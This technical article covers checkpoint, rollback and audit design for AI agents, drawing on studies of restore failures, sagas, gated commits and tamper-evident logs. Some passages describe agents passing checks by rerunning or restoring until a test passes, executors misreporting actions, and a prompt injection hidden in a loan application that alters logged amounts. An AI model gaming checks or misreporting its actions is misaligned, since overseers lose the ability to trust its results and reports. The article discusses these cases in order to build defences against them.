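An agent that rewinds whenever a check fails can produce the same effect without intending to, as can a tree search that tries many branches and keeps the one that passes. Besides tests, random checks include language models that review code and give different answers to the same question.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If no test covers the part of the program that contains the defect, every run passes and repeating the check does not help. If the runs all use the same random choices, they also all give the same result.

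Software engineers have a similar problem with *flaky* tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses the same formula to calculate how many reruns a failing flaky test needs before it is likely to pass. Engineers often take such a pass as a sign that the failure was a false alarm.

That conclusion is risky because a flaky test can still detect a real fault. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined 2,343 tests from Google's Chromium browser project that had exposed a real fault in at least one build, and found that 897 of them (38%) had been flaky in another. Chromium developers are expected to investigate a failure only if it recurs in all five reruns. With $q = 0.1$, a real failure has a 41% chance of passing at least one of those reruns, in which case nobody would have to investigate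 it.

### Keeping the first result or counting the attempts

One solution is to save the first run's results and reuse them. AWS's *Determinism during replay*, a guide to its durable execution service, tells developers to put random choices, clock readings and outside look-ups inside recorded steps, so that a second run reads the saved values. LangChain gives the same advice for LangGraph tasks.

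A recorded step can fail to preserve a check's result in two ways. The first arises because AWS promises the result of the first successful completion. If a test reports a defect by raising an error, the step hasn't completed successfully, so a retry may run it again with a different selection. The step should instead return "failed" as an ordinary value. The second occurred in the release example, when the process died after the test found the defect but before anything saved the result.

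A developer can close that second gap by starting the random number generator from the same number, called a *seed*, so that it makes the same choices every time. Memoir uses this technique to make its protected programs repeatable. If the release agent calculates the seed from the contents of the code, a second run on the same code picks the same tests and should find the same defect. A seed doesn't help with tests that vary for other reasons, such as timing or a slow network.

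If some variation is unavoidable, the program should count every attempt, and a restore must not reset the count. One program that Parno and colleagues built limits password guesses. If a restore reset the number of wrong guesses, someone could guess without limit by restoring repeatedly. The agent runtime in Zhang and Liu's *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) keeps its count in a ledger outside the restorable state and allows at most three recovery attempts.

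The count is useful only with a rule for interpreting it. If every run has to pass, a defect gets through $n$ independent runs with probability $q^n$, which for $q = 0.1$ is 1% after two runs. Extra runs make this check stricter, but it also blocks good code whenever an unreliable test fails, and the average Chromium build had 250 flaky tests. A team could instead choose the number of runs and the required number of passes before it sees any results. Most importantly, the agent shouldn't be able to keep rerunning the check until it passes.

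### A study of 1,735 restores

Wu and colleagues measured how often the five failures occur. They used 241 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 tasks from AgentBench, a benchmark with shell, database and simulated household tasks. An agent using DeepSeek-v4 performed all 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions.

Each execution ran to the end while the researchers' software recorded its steps and checkpoints. The software then identified which later steps depended on which pieces of state, and listed possible failures. To see which of those failures happened, it restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own restore mechanism. It ran the later steps three times from the same checkpoint to test for divergent replays.

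| System | Missing state | Parts from different moments | Changed outside world | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

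*Share of executions in which each failure occurred at least once (347 per system).*

The differences mostly follow from what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state but not the agent's files, so most of their restores left something out. They save that state at a single boundary between steps, which is why none of their restores combined parts from different moments.

Hermes and Cline save files, but a restore can leave the files and the conversation at different points. Cline lets the user restore one without the other. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. Nous Research says this is meant to make the conversation match the files, which works if the user goes back one turn. If the checkpoint is five turns old, messages from four later turns remain, including any test results.

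E2B showed neither of these failures because its snapshot captures the sandbox's disk and memory at the same instant and restores them together. This wouldn't protect an agent whose conversation is stored on another server, because the snapshot doesn't include it. Half of the E2B executions still diverged on replay, because the model can write something different even when the machine is restored exactly.

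Unrecorded effects were rare because few of the tasks changed anything lasting in an outside service.

### How much the percentages mean

The two highest figures, about two thirds, include restores that may have caused no harm. Wu and colleagues counted a failure only if it involved "security-relevant" state, but they defined this as any state that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if it changed, which includes most of the files an agent works on. A replay that solved the task correctly by a different route could also count as divergent.

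The researchers inspected every execution by hand and agreed with their software's findings 99.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the software applied the definitions correctly. It doesn't show that the definitions are right, because the inspection used the same ones.

Crab's crash tests give a better idea of the practical harm because they graded the final result. Missing state ruined most of the command-line tasks but none of the bug fixes, as long as the files were restored along with the conversation.

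The rates also depend on when each system saved its checkpoints. CrewAI's rate for changes in the outside world is zero because its checkpoint came at the start of the task, before the agent had learned anything about it that could go out of date. A CrewAI developer who saved after every model call would probably get a different figure. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers chose to take a snapshot after every tool call. Wu and colleagues say the figures describe these configurations and do not rank the systems by security.

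The study best supports the conclusion that these mismatches are ordinary. Nobody tampered with the checkpoints, and the restore mechanisms worked as designed. Wu and colleagues also showed that someone with limited influence over an agent's instructions or tools could use such mismatches to cause real harm.

### Restoring linked parts together

The simplest remedy is to restore the conversation and the files to the same point. Claude Code has an option that restores both. A program that calls `rewindFiles()` has to handle the conversation separately. To go back several turns in Hermes, a user can run `/undo` to remove them from the conversation and then `/rollback` to restore the files. Hermes leaves the remaining turns in place if they ended before the checkpoint.

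This can also help the agent do its job, as AgentRewind's tests showed. If a developer keeps the conversation and adds a message about the restored state, as Planarian does, the message should also say that test results from after the checkpoint no longer apply.

Restoring both parts doesn't always make earlier test results valid again. By default, a Hermes rollback skips files that the user has edited by hand, so the resulting workspace combines restored files with newer ones. If that combination never existed before, no earlier test result applies to it.

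### Rerunning checks after a restore

The advice to rerun checks after a restore is compatible with the advice to keep the first result if each result belongs to an exact version of the thing it describes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties every test verdict to the versions of the code and testing program, and to the environment in which the test ran. The verdict never changes. If code fails and the agent corrects it, the corrected code is a new version without a verdict.

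A program can follow this rule by hashing the workspace to get a fingerprint for each version:

```python
def run_check(name, workspace):
    version = fingerprint(workspace)           # files, test tools and settings
    past = results.get(name, version)          # stored outside the recovery boundary
    if past.outcome is not None:
        return past.outcome                    # this exact version has a result
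    if past.attempts >= 3:
        raise AskAPerson(f"{name} has not finished on this version")
    results.add_attempt(name, version)         # counts even if the process dies
    outcome = run(name, workspace, seed=version)
    results.save(name, version, outcome)
    return outcome
```

In the rounding-error example, the agent has to call this function before a release instead of relying on the conversation. The restored files have a different fingerprint from the repaired ones, so the earlier pass doesn't apply. The function either returns the failure already on record for that version or runs the tests. If the developer later brings back the repaired version, the function immediately returns its still-valid pass.

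If the process dies after the tests expose the defect, the next run uses the same seed and selects the same tests, so the release agent also gets a consistent answer.

An agent can still get a new selection of tests by changing the code, even if it only edits a comment, so repeated small edits would have the same effect as repeated restores. To prevent this, the program can keep a list of tests that have failed during the task and include them in every later run.

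### Choosing a checkpoint that passed its checks

A program also needs to track which checkpoints passed their checks, since the latest one may not have. In Zhang and Liu's example, an agent saves an approved version of a document, then an experimental version that fails a required check. When a later tool call fails, the system restores the newest checkpoint, which is the rejected version.

The test used 20 pairs of documents, each made up of an approved text and a language model's rewrite that broke a requirement, such as keeping a particular citation. In every case, a system that always restored the newest checkpoint started from the rejected version, while one that consulted the record of checks started from the approved version. The model then repaired the document, and all 40 runs ended with a file that passed.

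The starting point can matter even if the final document passes, unless the final check covers everything that made the first version acceptable. In these tests, the final check looked only for an exact piece of text. A manager who approves a contract has usually read much more than one clause, and a repaired draft could pass the automatic check while containing other changes that the manager never saw.

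A past result can also expire without any change to the files. In another experiment, Zhang and Liu started from identical saved data and varied the conditions at the time of the failure. Their runtime had to continue in some cases and stop in others, where the evidence for the checkpoint had expired or an outside effect was still unresolved. It decided correctly in all 36 runs. The researchers supplied the rules and the facts, so this shows that a program can enforce such decisions, but not that it can work them out itself.

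Before relying on a checkpoint, the program should also confirm that the restore worked. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can recover from errors, compares the restored state with recorded tool outputs, database values and fingerprints. The model may act only if they match. This works well for a test environment that the benchmark controls, but it can't confirm that a bank or a mailbox still matches the agent's record of it.

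### Saving exact times and versions

Some saved facts change their meaning after a restore because the agent recorded them in words that depend on when or where they are read. If an agent notes that it should use "the price now", the note refers to a different price after a restore a week later. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such references in their executions. The most common were "now" (222), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83).

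They recommend saving the specific time, object or version instead. For the list of employees, the difference might look like this:

- *Vague*: "Send the report to current staff."
- *Specific*: "Send the report to the 14 people in revision 212 of the staff directory, read on 4 December at 16:05. Read the directory again before sending."

The specific note makes part of $\Gamma$ easy to compute. After a restore, the program compares revision 212 with the directory's latest revision and requests a new list if they differ. The last sentence of the note is important because an exact value can be as outdated as a vague one. AWS's advice to record outside values once has the same limitation, because it keeps a replay consistent with the original run but not with the present. The saved note therefore needs to include both the value the agent used and the condition for replacing it.

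More detail in a checkpoint can also make a replay less likely to diverge. Wu and colleagues traced many of the differences to details missing from the restored state, such as the order of the remaining steps, what counts as a correct result, or which software was installed. A model has to fill in these details again after each restore and may do so differently. A checkpoint that contains "run the full test suite, then build the release with Python 3.12" leaves the model less to fill in than one that contains "finish the release".

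Rechecking the outside world still leaves an interval between the check and the action. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this problem in agents that hadn't been restored, using 66 tasks in which something could change after the agent checked it. Three countermeasures together, including one that fuses separate tool calls, reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. A restore makes the interval much longer, since the check may be days old when the agent acts on it. The final check is therefore safest inside the action itself. For example, the document service could send the report only if every recipient is on the staff list at that moment.

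## Reversing outside effects or holding them back

Rechecking the facts just before an action prevents some mistakes, but not all. The agent may have booked a hotel, charged a card or emailed a customer before anyone notices a mistake, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo any of that. Depending on the action, a program may be able to reverse such effects afterwards or hold them back until the work that requested them is complete.

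### Four kinds of action

| Kind of action | Example | How to undo it | What may remain |
| - | - | - | - |
| Restorable from a copy | Editing a file | Put the saved copy back | Nothing, unless someone has edited or used the file since |
| Reversible by a new action | Giving a contractor access to a folder | Remove the access | Whatever the contractor has already read |
| Reversible for a time or at a cost | Booking a hotel room | Cancel before the deadline or pay a fee | The fee |
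| Irreversible | Sending an email | Nothing; a second email can only correct it | The email |

The same tool can perform more than one kind of action, and an action's kind can change over time. A booking may be free to cancel today and non-refundable tomorrow, so a program deciding during a restore whether it can undo the booking has to check the current date instead of relying on the kind recorded when the agent acted.

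Usually a person labels each action as reversible or irreversible. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system that holds back irreversible actions, this is the person who writes the *adapter*, a short piece of code that connects a tool to the system. If they label a reversible action as irreversible, the system delays it unnecessarily. Labeling an irreversible action as reversible is worse, because the action runs immediately and the mistake shows up only when the system tries to undo it.

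### Compensation and sagas

A *compensation* is a new action that reverses the meaning of an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method on this in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. An ordinary database transaction takes effect completely or not at all, but a long one can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. A *saga* splits the work into smaller transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which takes effect immediately and has its own compensation $C_i$. If $T_{k+1}$ fails, the program runs the compensations for the finished steps in reverse:

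$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Other people can see and use the result of each step before the saga finishes, so compensation is different from restoring a copy. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 50 units to a shop's stock count of 100, and the shop then sells 20, leaving a count of 130. Restoring the old count of 100 would ignore the sales, while subtracting 50 gives the correct count of 80.

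*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes the aim of compensation as undoing a transaction without undoing the later transactions that read its data. Compensation guarantees only a consistent result, which may differ from the state the database would have reached without the mistake. If the shop had sold 120 units because of the inflated count, subtracting 50 would correctly give a count of −20, but 20 customers would be waiting for goods that don't exist.

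### Cloudflare's rollback handlers

Cloudflare Workflows, a durable execution engine like Temporal, added sagas in June 2026. Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau (2026), in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, explain that a developer can now attach a *rollback handler*, a function that compensates for a step, to the step itself. A card payment in an online shop might look like this:

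```js
await step.do(
  "charge card",
  async () => card.charge({ amount: 500, idempotencyKey: "order-17:charge" }),
  {
    rollback: async () => {
      const charge = await card.find("order-17:charge");   // did the charge happen?
      if (charge) {
        await card.refund({ id: charge.id, idempotencyKey: "order-17:refund" });
      }
    },
    rollbackConfig: {
      retries: { limit: 10, delay: "30 seconds", backoff: "exponential" },
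    },
  },
);
```

The handlers run only when the whole workflow is about to fail. If the developer's code catches an error and carries on, nothing is undone at that point. The handlers also can't rewind a workflow that finished normally, even if the user is unhappy with the result.

Cloudflare runs the handlers one at a time, in the reverse of the order the steps started, since parallel steps may finish in a different order. If the engine restarts during a rollback, it still has the record of which steps ran but may have lost the handlers, which were only in memory. It recovers them by rebuilding the workflow from its log, as Temporal does.

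Each handler has its own retry and timeout settings. Because retries can run a handler more than once, the refund needs an idempotency key, just as the charge does. Cloudflare's *Sleeping and retrying* describes an error that a handler can raise to stop its retries immediately when retrying won't fix the problem.

If a handler still fails after its last retry, Cloudflare records the rollback as failed and doesn't run the remaining handlers. For example, a workflow might reserve stock, charge a card and then fail to create the shipment. It should then refund the card and release the stock, in that order. If the refund service is still down at the last retry, the stock also stays reserved. The hand-written code that Kavitha and colleagues show for comparison alerts a person about the failed undo and goes on to the next one, which is better when the undos don't depend on each other. A developer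 can get the same behavior on Cloudflare by catching the error inside the handler and sending an alert, but Cloudflare would then presumably count the failed refund as a success.

The failed step may need undoing too, because it may have charged the card before the error. Its handler receives no output from the step to show whether the charge went through.

The bank-transfer example in Kavitha and colleagues' post shows how easy it is to get this wrong. The debit handler returns the money to the sender's account without checking that the debit happened, so the sender could receive money that the bank never took. The credit handler does nothing if it receives no output, even though the credit may have gone through, so the recipient could keep money that the sender has got back. It is safer to check with the provider first, as the code above does, although a lookup can miss a very recent charge.

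### Who chooses the compensation

In a fixed workflow, the developer can write a compensating action for every step. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the developer can only pair each tool with another that reverses it, or let a model choose how to reverse each step.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) relies heavily on a language model. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, the model first plans the whole task, including a compensation for each step, and then turns the plan into code. If a step fails, the code runs the compensations in reverse order and the model makes a new plan.

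Perera and colleagues' own system, RAC, leaves the planning to the agent and adds a fixed program that records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, the program takes up to three steps:

1. It tries the call again if the error seems temporary.
2. It asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that also fails, it undoes everything in the log in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's context.

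To find the compensation for a call, RAC looks for a pair such as `book_flight` and `cancel_flight` in the developer's settings and in the tool's own definition. It queries a model only if it finds no pair in either place.

Perera and colleagues tested SagaLLM, RAC and a plain LangGraph agent on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The plain agent succeeded on 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. SagaLLM and RAC both scored between 97% and 100% on all three types of task.

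In a harder task, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the plain agent never managed this in three attempts, SagaLLM did once, and RAC did twice. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three systems failed every time.

Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits and ran it on a scheduling task with a permanently broken machine. It did ten rounds of planning, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

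RAC's advantage seems to come from having a fixed program decide when to undo things and in what order, rather than from having developers choose the compensations. A model chose them in most of these runs. When Perera and colleagues tried hand-written pairs on seven tasks, RAC solved all seven in every run, whether the pairs were hand-written or chosen by a model. (Elsewhere the paper gives a lower figure for one of these tasks.) The evidence is thin, because there were only three runs per task and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it.

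If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is risky. Perera and colleagues explain that a tool that prints text has no "unprint", and stopping with an error each time would interrupt a lot of harmless work. But email tools usually have no "unsend" either, so RAC could send an email, undo everything else and report a complete rollback. A developer can avoid this by labelling each tool without a compensation as either harmless or irreversible.

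A log of tool calls may also lack the information needed to undo them. RAC fills in the details of a compensation from the inputs and outputs of earlier calls, but a call that changes a customer's address normally contains only the new address. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that fixed scripts should carry out critical changes, partly because a script can first write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

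### Rolling back business data

In August 2025, the data-backup company Rubrik launched a commercial product of this kind, Agent Rewind, which is unrelated to the research system AgentRewind. According to Rubrik, it keeps a permanent record of an agent's inputs, memory and tool calls, and can reverse the agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. It takes snapshots of systems that Rubrik's software already monitors. Devvret Rishi, Rubrik's general manager of AI, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers, and actions outside a customer's own systems, are harder to undo.

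Rubrik says the product undoes only the agent's changes and leaves others alone. This is simple if nobody has touched the same data since, but business records change all day. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a customer's credit limit from $1,000 to $5,000. What an undo should do depends on what happened next:

- An employee corrected the customer's address. The undo can restore the old limit and keep the new address.
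- An employee spoke to the customer and set the limit to $4,000. Restoring $1,000 would overwrite a legitimate decision.
- A salesperson accepted an order for $3,000 because the limit allowed it. Restoring $1,000 overwrites nothing, but the order is now over the limit.

A program can detect the second case by checking that the field still has the value the agent wrote:

```python
def undo(change):
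    restored = db.set_if_unchanged(change.record, change.field,
                                   expected=change.new_value,
                                   value=change.old_value)
    if not restored:
        ask_a_person(change)       # someone has changed this field since
```

The database has to compare and replace the value in one operation, or an employee could change it between the two steps. This check doesn't detect the salesperson's order, which is in a different record. Finding it would require a log of which decisions relied on the limit, and a person would still have to decide whether to honour the order.

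Mistakes are easier to catch before anyone has relied on them. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, told IT Brew about a cleaning company whose agent updates records of completed jobs. A second agent now collects new records in a temporary space and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake if the first agent appears to have overwritten a good record.

### Holding actions back with Atomix

Nobody can undo a sent email, so the only protection is a gated commit, which holds the email until the work that led to it is final. Atomix does this for *transactions*, which are groups of tool calls that must succeed or fail together.

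Take an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix handles the trip in four stages:

1. The agent calls its tools. The reservations go through immediately because a program can cancel them. The email stops at its adapter, and the agent receives a reply saying that the message is in a queue.
2. When every call has returned, the controlling program *seals* the transaction, so that nothing more can join it.
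3. Atomix waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish and checks that nothing the agent read has changed.
4. If all is well, Atomix *commits* the transaction and sends the email. Otherwise it *aborts* the transaction, discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

The wait in the third stage follows a simple rule. Atomix numbers tool calls in order. Let $e(T)$ be the highest number in transaction $T$, and $R(T)$ the set of resources that $T$ read or changed. Each resource $r$ has a *frontier*, a number that reaches $e$ only when all transactions with lower numbers have finished with $r$. Atomix commits $T$ only when

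$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ in } R(T)$$

Suppose transaction 5 is cancelling order 12 while transaction 7 has an email ready to confirm a new delivery address for the same order. Atomix holds the email until the cancellation is complete. The order then no longer matches what the agent in transaction 7 read, so Atomix aborts that transaction and retries it with current information. An agent working on order 13 doesn't have to wait.

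### The email test

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether each method would prevent an email from going out when something cancelled the work behind it. They used five causes of cancellation and ran 100 trials of each:

| Why the transaction aborted | No protection | Compensation | Replay from a checkpoint | Gated commit | Gated commit, email labelled wrongly |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| A tool failed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
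| The system chose another branch | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Something the agent had read changed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A final check rejected the work | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A step timed out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total out of 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 300 |

*Emails that went out although the system had cancelled the work.*

Compensation failed for four of the five causes because the email had already been sent and no later action could recall it. Replay failed in 40% of trials because it repeated the call that sent the email. In another 500 trials where the email was supposed to be sent, every method delivered it every time, so the gate wasn't just blocking everything.

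Every cell in the table is either 0 or 100, so the results follow directly from how each method works. Running each case 100 times therefore adds little, and the table can't show how often an agent in ordinary use would send an email too early.

Two older ways of holding an action back also let no emails through, so the test is evidence for gating in general more than for Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage is that developers write less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with about 30 or 50 for the other two.

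Atomix enforces whatever labels it receives and can't detect a wrong one. The last column shows that when the adapter didn't mark email as irreversible, 60% of the unwanted messages went out. In a second test, a wrong label let through 17 irreversible actions in 200 trials. Missing compensations caused 35 failures in 200, but Atomix raised an alert about those.

Atomix's own processing takes only about 8 millionths of a second per step, so most of the delay comes from waiting for other work. An agent that hangs can block everyone else who needs the same resource until the controlling program gives up on it.

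The reply that a call has been queued is also a limitation, because it doesn't contain the call's result. If Atomix held back the payment in the invoice workflow, the agent would have no payment identifier and couldn't file the receipt. The agent would have to make the payment at the end of one transaction and file the receipt in the next.

A gate controls when an action happens, so checking whether the action is right requires a separate test. In 22 trials with invalid work, Atomix alone committed the work every time. With a content check added before the commit, it committed none. A transaction with two irreversible actions can also fail halfway, because Atomix has to release them one at a time and the second may fail after the first has been released.

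For tasks without irreversible steps, a gate may make little difference. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail at random on retail tasks from τ-bench. Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly and replay from checkpoints completed 53%, a difference too small to show which is better. The other methods completed at most 7%.

### Checking a whole task before it takes effect

Atomix usually groups a few related calls. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction, because some mistakes appear only when steps are combined. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each step is reasonable, but if part of the key ended up in the summary, the message would reveal it. A check of the message alone might not recognise that text as part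 of a key.

Cordon therefore records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. While the agent works, its file changes go into a private copy of the workspace, and its messages and outside requests wait in an *outbox*. At the end, Cordon checks the complete task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. It then either applies the file changes and sends the messages and requests, or discards them all.

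A crash could still interrupt this last stage, so Cordon first writes a list of everything it is about to commit. What it does after a restart depends on how far it had got:

| Point of the crash | What Cordon does |
| - | - |
| Before any command ran | Aborts the task |
| Partway through the commands | Asks for a manual review |
| During the final check | Runs the check again |
| After the check, while committing | Compares the files with the list, then finishes or rolls back |
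| After a message may have left | Doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in which the agent's steps together broke a rule. Without protection, the agent broke the rule in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented 14 of these violations, and Cordon prevented all 45. The tasks target the problem Cordon is meant to solve, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would be needed.

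The delay depends mostly on approvals. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the approver accepted every request. When the approver refused the risky requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the tasks with refused requests ended early. On ordinary tasks from τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, agents did about equally well with and without Cordon.

Cordon protects only the tools that go through it. It blocks a plugin whose effects it can't observe, or records that the action fell outside its protection. Treating a whole task as one transaction also rules out some tasks, such as emailing a supplier and waiting for the answer, because the email would stay in the outbox until the task ended.

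*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes smaller transactions for agents that analyse data. Each round of exploring, running code and checking the result is its own transaction, and a failed round leaves no trace in the agent's workspace or memory.

### Returning the old result or starting a fork

A gate cannot hold back an action it has already released. In the invoice workflow, the user noticed the misfiled receipt after the run had finished, by which time any gate would have released the payment. When the restored agent requests the payment again, the system needs a way to recognise that it has already been made.

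ACRFence, the defence that Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose, keeps an *effect log*, a durable record of outside effects that a rewind can't erase. A program between the agent and its tools records each irreversible call, with its details and the branch it came from. After a restore, a small model compares each new irreversible call with the log:

- If the new call has the same meaning as an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running the call. A different reference number or time doesn't count as a change in meaning.
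- If the meaning is different, for example because the amount or the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the earlier record. The call can go ahead only on an explicit fork with a new branch identifier.
- If the agent tries to use an approval it has already used, ACRFence informs it before the call goes out.

In the invoice workflow, the restored agent would receive the original payment's identifier and then file the receipt in the right folder. If it had switched to another supplier, it would have to stop until someone confirmed the fork.

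Zheng, Yang and colleagues didn't implement ACRFence in their paper, so it doesn't show how accurate the comparison would be or how long it would take. They acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or that someone could mislead it. The more serious error is mistaking a new payment for a repeat, because the supplier doesn't get paid and the agent holds an old receipt that seems to prove otherwise. If the model mistakes a repeat for a new payment, a person only has to answer an unnecessary question. When the model is in doubt, it should therefore treat the two calls as different.

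Many tools don't need a model for this, because ordinary code can compare the fields that the developer selects for an idempotency key. A model is more useful for tools where nobody has selected those fields. As with repeated approvals, even a perfect model couldn't tell an accidental repeat from a deliberate second payment with the same details, so a user who wants to make a second payment has to start a fork.

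ACRFence also acts only when the restored agent makes a call, so it would miss an orphaned effect like the rented server that an agent no longer wanted after going back. The restore itself could deal with this by going through every effect recorded since the checkpoint:

```python
def settle(checkpoint):
    for effect in reversed(effect_log.since(checkpoint)):
        can_undo = effect.undo is not None and now() < effect.deadline
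        if ask_user(effect, can_undo) == "undo":
            effect.undo(idempotency_key=effect_key(effect.id, "undo"))
            effect_log.mark_reversed(effect.id)
```

The last line matters if the user has the payment reversed and the agent later needs to pay the invoice after all. Without it, the log would still list the payment as complete and return the old receipt, and the supplier would not be paid. The new payment also needs a new idempotency key.

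## What checkpoint stores record, keep and expose

A rewind leaves an effect log intact but may erase the agent's own history. According to LangChain, LangGraph keeps the original history after a fork. Google's ADK also keeps requests that have been undone. With either system, someone can later see what the agent did before the user went back.

Coding assistants tend to delete more. Claude Code discards old file snapshots based on both their number and age. Anthropic mentions one exception: Claude Code keeps the first snapshot of each file longer, because an extension for the VS Code editor compares later versions with it. After a long session, a person could therefore see how a file looked at the start and recently, but possibly not in between, when a mistake may have happened.

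### Why a checkpoint history is not an audit log

An audit log should let an outsider establish what a system did. Even a complete checkpoint history can't do this on its own, because it records the agent's state and not the outside world. For example, if two processes act on the same approval, the history may show one branch with one payment while the bank recorded two.

LangGraph's history can also contain steps that never ran. When a developer enters a payment by hand and names `pay` as the node, the new checkpoint lists `pay` as the source of the value. Someone who reads the history later could easily mistake that value for a real result from `pay`.

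If a crash interrupts a payment, the checkpoint history may not show the payment at all. The agent's program also needs write access to the checkpoint database to save its work, so a faulty or manipulated program may be able to change old entries. An investigator needs a record that is written before the action and that the agent can't edit.

### Logging an action before it happens

LogAct, a research system from Meta, makes such a log the centre of the agent. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, split the agent loop into four parts that work through a shared log:

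1. The *driver* asks the model what to do next and adds the proposed action to the log.
2. One or more *voters* check the proposal and add their votes. A voter can be a fixed rule or a language model.
3. The *decider* counts the votes and adds a decision to go ahead or stop.
4. The *executor* carries out the approved action and adds the result.

Each part may add only certain kinds of entry to the log. The executor is the part most likely to misbehave, because it runs code that the model wrote, so it is not allowed to add votes or decisions. The log takes little space. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the agent's initial instructions.

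If LogAct's executor crashes, the log contains an approved action without a result. The restarted executor reports the crash rather than automatically rerunning the action. The model then proposes steps to find out how far the action got and to finish or reverse it, and the voters check those steps too. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a clean recovery, since it depends on the model's judgment.

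They also define when a log is accurate. Let $I_1, \dots, I_n$ be the approved actions and $E_0$ the environment at the start. The log and the environment are *consistent* if, for every $k$, the environment after action $k$ is what faithfully carrying out $I_1, \dots, I_k$ on $E_0$ would produce. This version assumes that nobody else changes the environment. A rewind can break consistency. If a user restores the files to their state after action 3 while the log runs to action 7, the log no longer describes the files, so the log must also record the restore.

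Consistency can also fail if a harmful action gets past the voters and changes the executor so that it misreports later actions. The log would still record what the agent had permission to do, but someone would have to compare it with the environment to find out what the agent did.

### Making changes to the log detectable

LogAct's access rules limit what each part of the agent can write. *Janus* protects against a different problem, that someone may change the stored log afterwards. In the system that Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, describes, each record carries a hash that depends on the record before it:

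$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, p_i, m_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the hash of the record's contents and $m_i$ is the record's header, which includes the time and the step. Changing, removing or reordering an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Janus also signs the log in blocks, so someone without the private key can't recompute the chain without detection.

An auditor needs only a copy of the log and the public key to check the log. One program checks the chain and the signatures, and another uses the inputs in the log to recalculate every decision to allow or refuse an action, without calling the model. Arslan's verifier checked 100 million records in just over four minutes on a laptop. In a separate 72-hour test, Arslan killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times and found no damage to the log's integrity.

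Janus saves the proposed action, the decision and any human approval before the action can happen. How firmly it enforces that decision depends on how the developer connects it. If Janus sits between the agent and an MCP tool server, it holds back the call itself. If the developer builds it into the agent with the Python library, Janus relies on the agent's program to obey a refusal, and a program that doesn't could still make a payment Janus refused.

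The log has other limits:

- Whoever holds the private key can write a complete and consistent false history. Publishing the latest hash somewhere else would expose this, but Janus doesn't do that yet.
- If someone cuts records off the end of an exported log, the rest still looks valid unless the export has a signed list of its contents or the auditor already knows the latest hash.
- The log can't show that an input was true. In one test, an instruction hidden in a loan application led the model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000, and every check used the smaller amount.
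- The MCP connection can deliver a call twice after a crash, because it doesn't pass the idempotency key on to the tool. Even here, the auditor has to ask the bank how many payments it received.

Arslan also found a failure that the first version of the audit missed. An agent proposed a payment of 100 and waited for approval, but Janus applied the approval to a payment of 1,000,000. Each record was valid by itself, so recalculating the decisions one at a time did not reveal the error. A restart between the approval request and the reply could cause the same error, because Janus had kept the original proposal only in memory. Janus now treats the logged proposal as fixed, and the audit checks whether the proposal changed.

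### Going back to study a decision

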